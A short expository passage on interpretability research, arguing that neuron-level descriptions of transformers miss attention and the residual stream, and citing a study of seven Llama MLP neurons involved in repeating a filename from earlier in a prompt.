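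Neuron descriptions can't cover attention, because attention blocks have no MLP neurons and add their own terms to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs in the stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could be good units for the MLPs, but researchers might still need something like an SAE to read the stream.

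Leaving out attention matters even for simple tasks. Shilov and colleagues found seven neurons that Llama needed to repeat the filename "Delta.exe" from earlier in a prompt. These neurons help Llama write the name at the end, but they can't have moved it there from earlier in the prompt, because an MLP processes each token separately. The researchers suggest that the neurons may work with attention heads known to copy text, but they did not test this.
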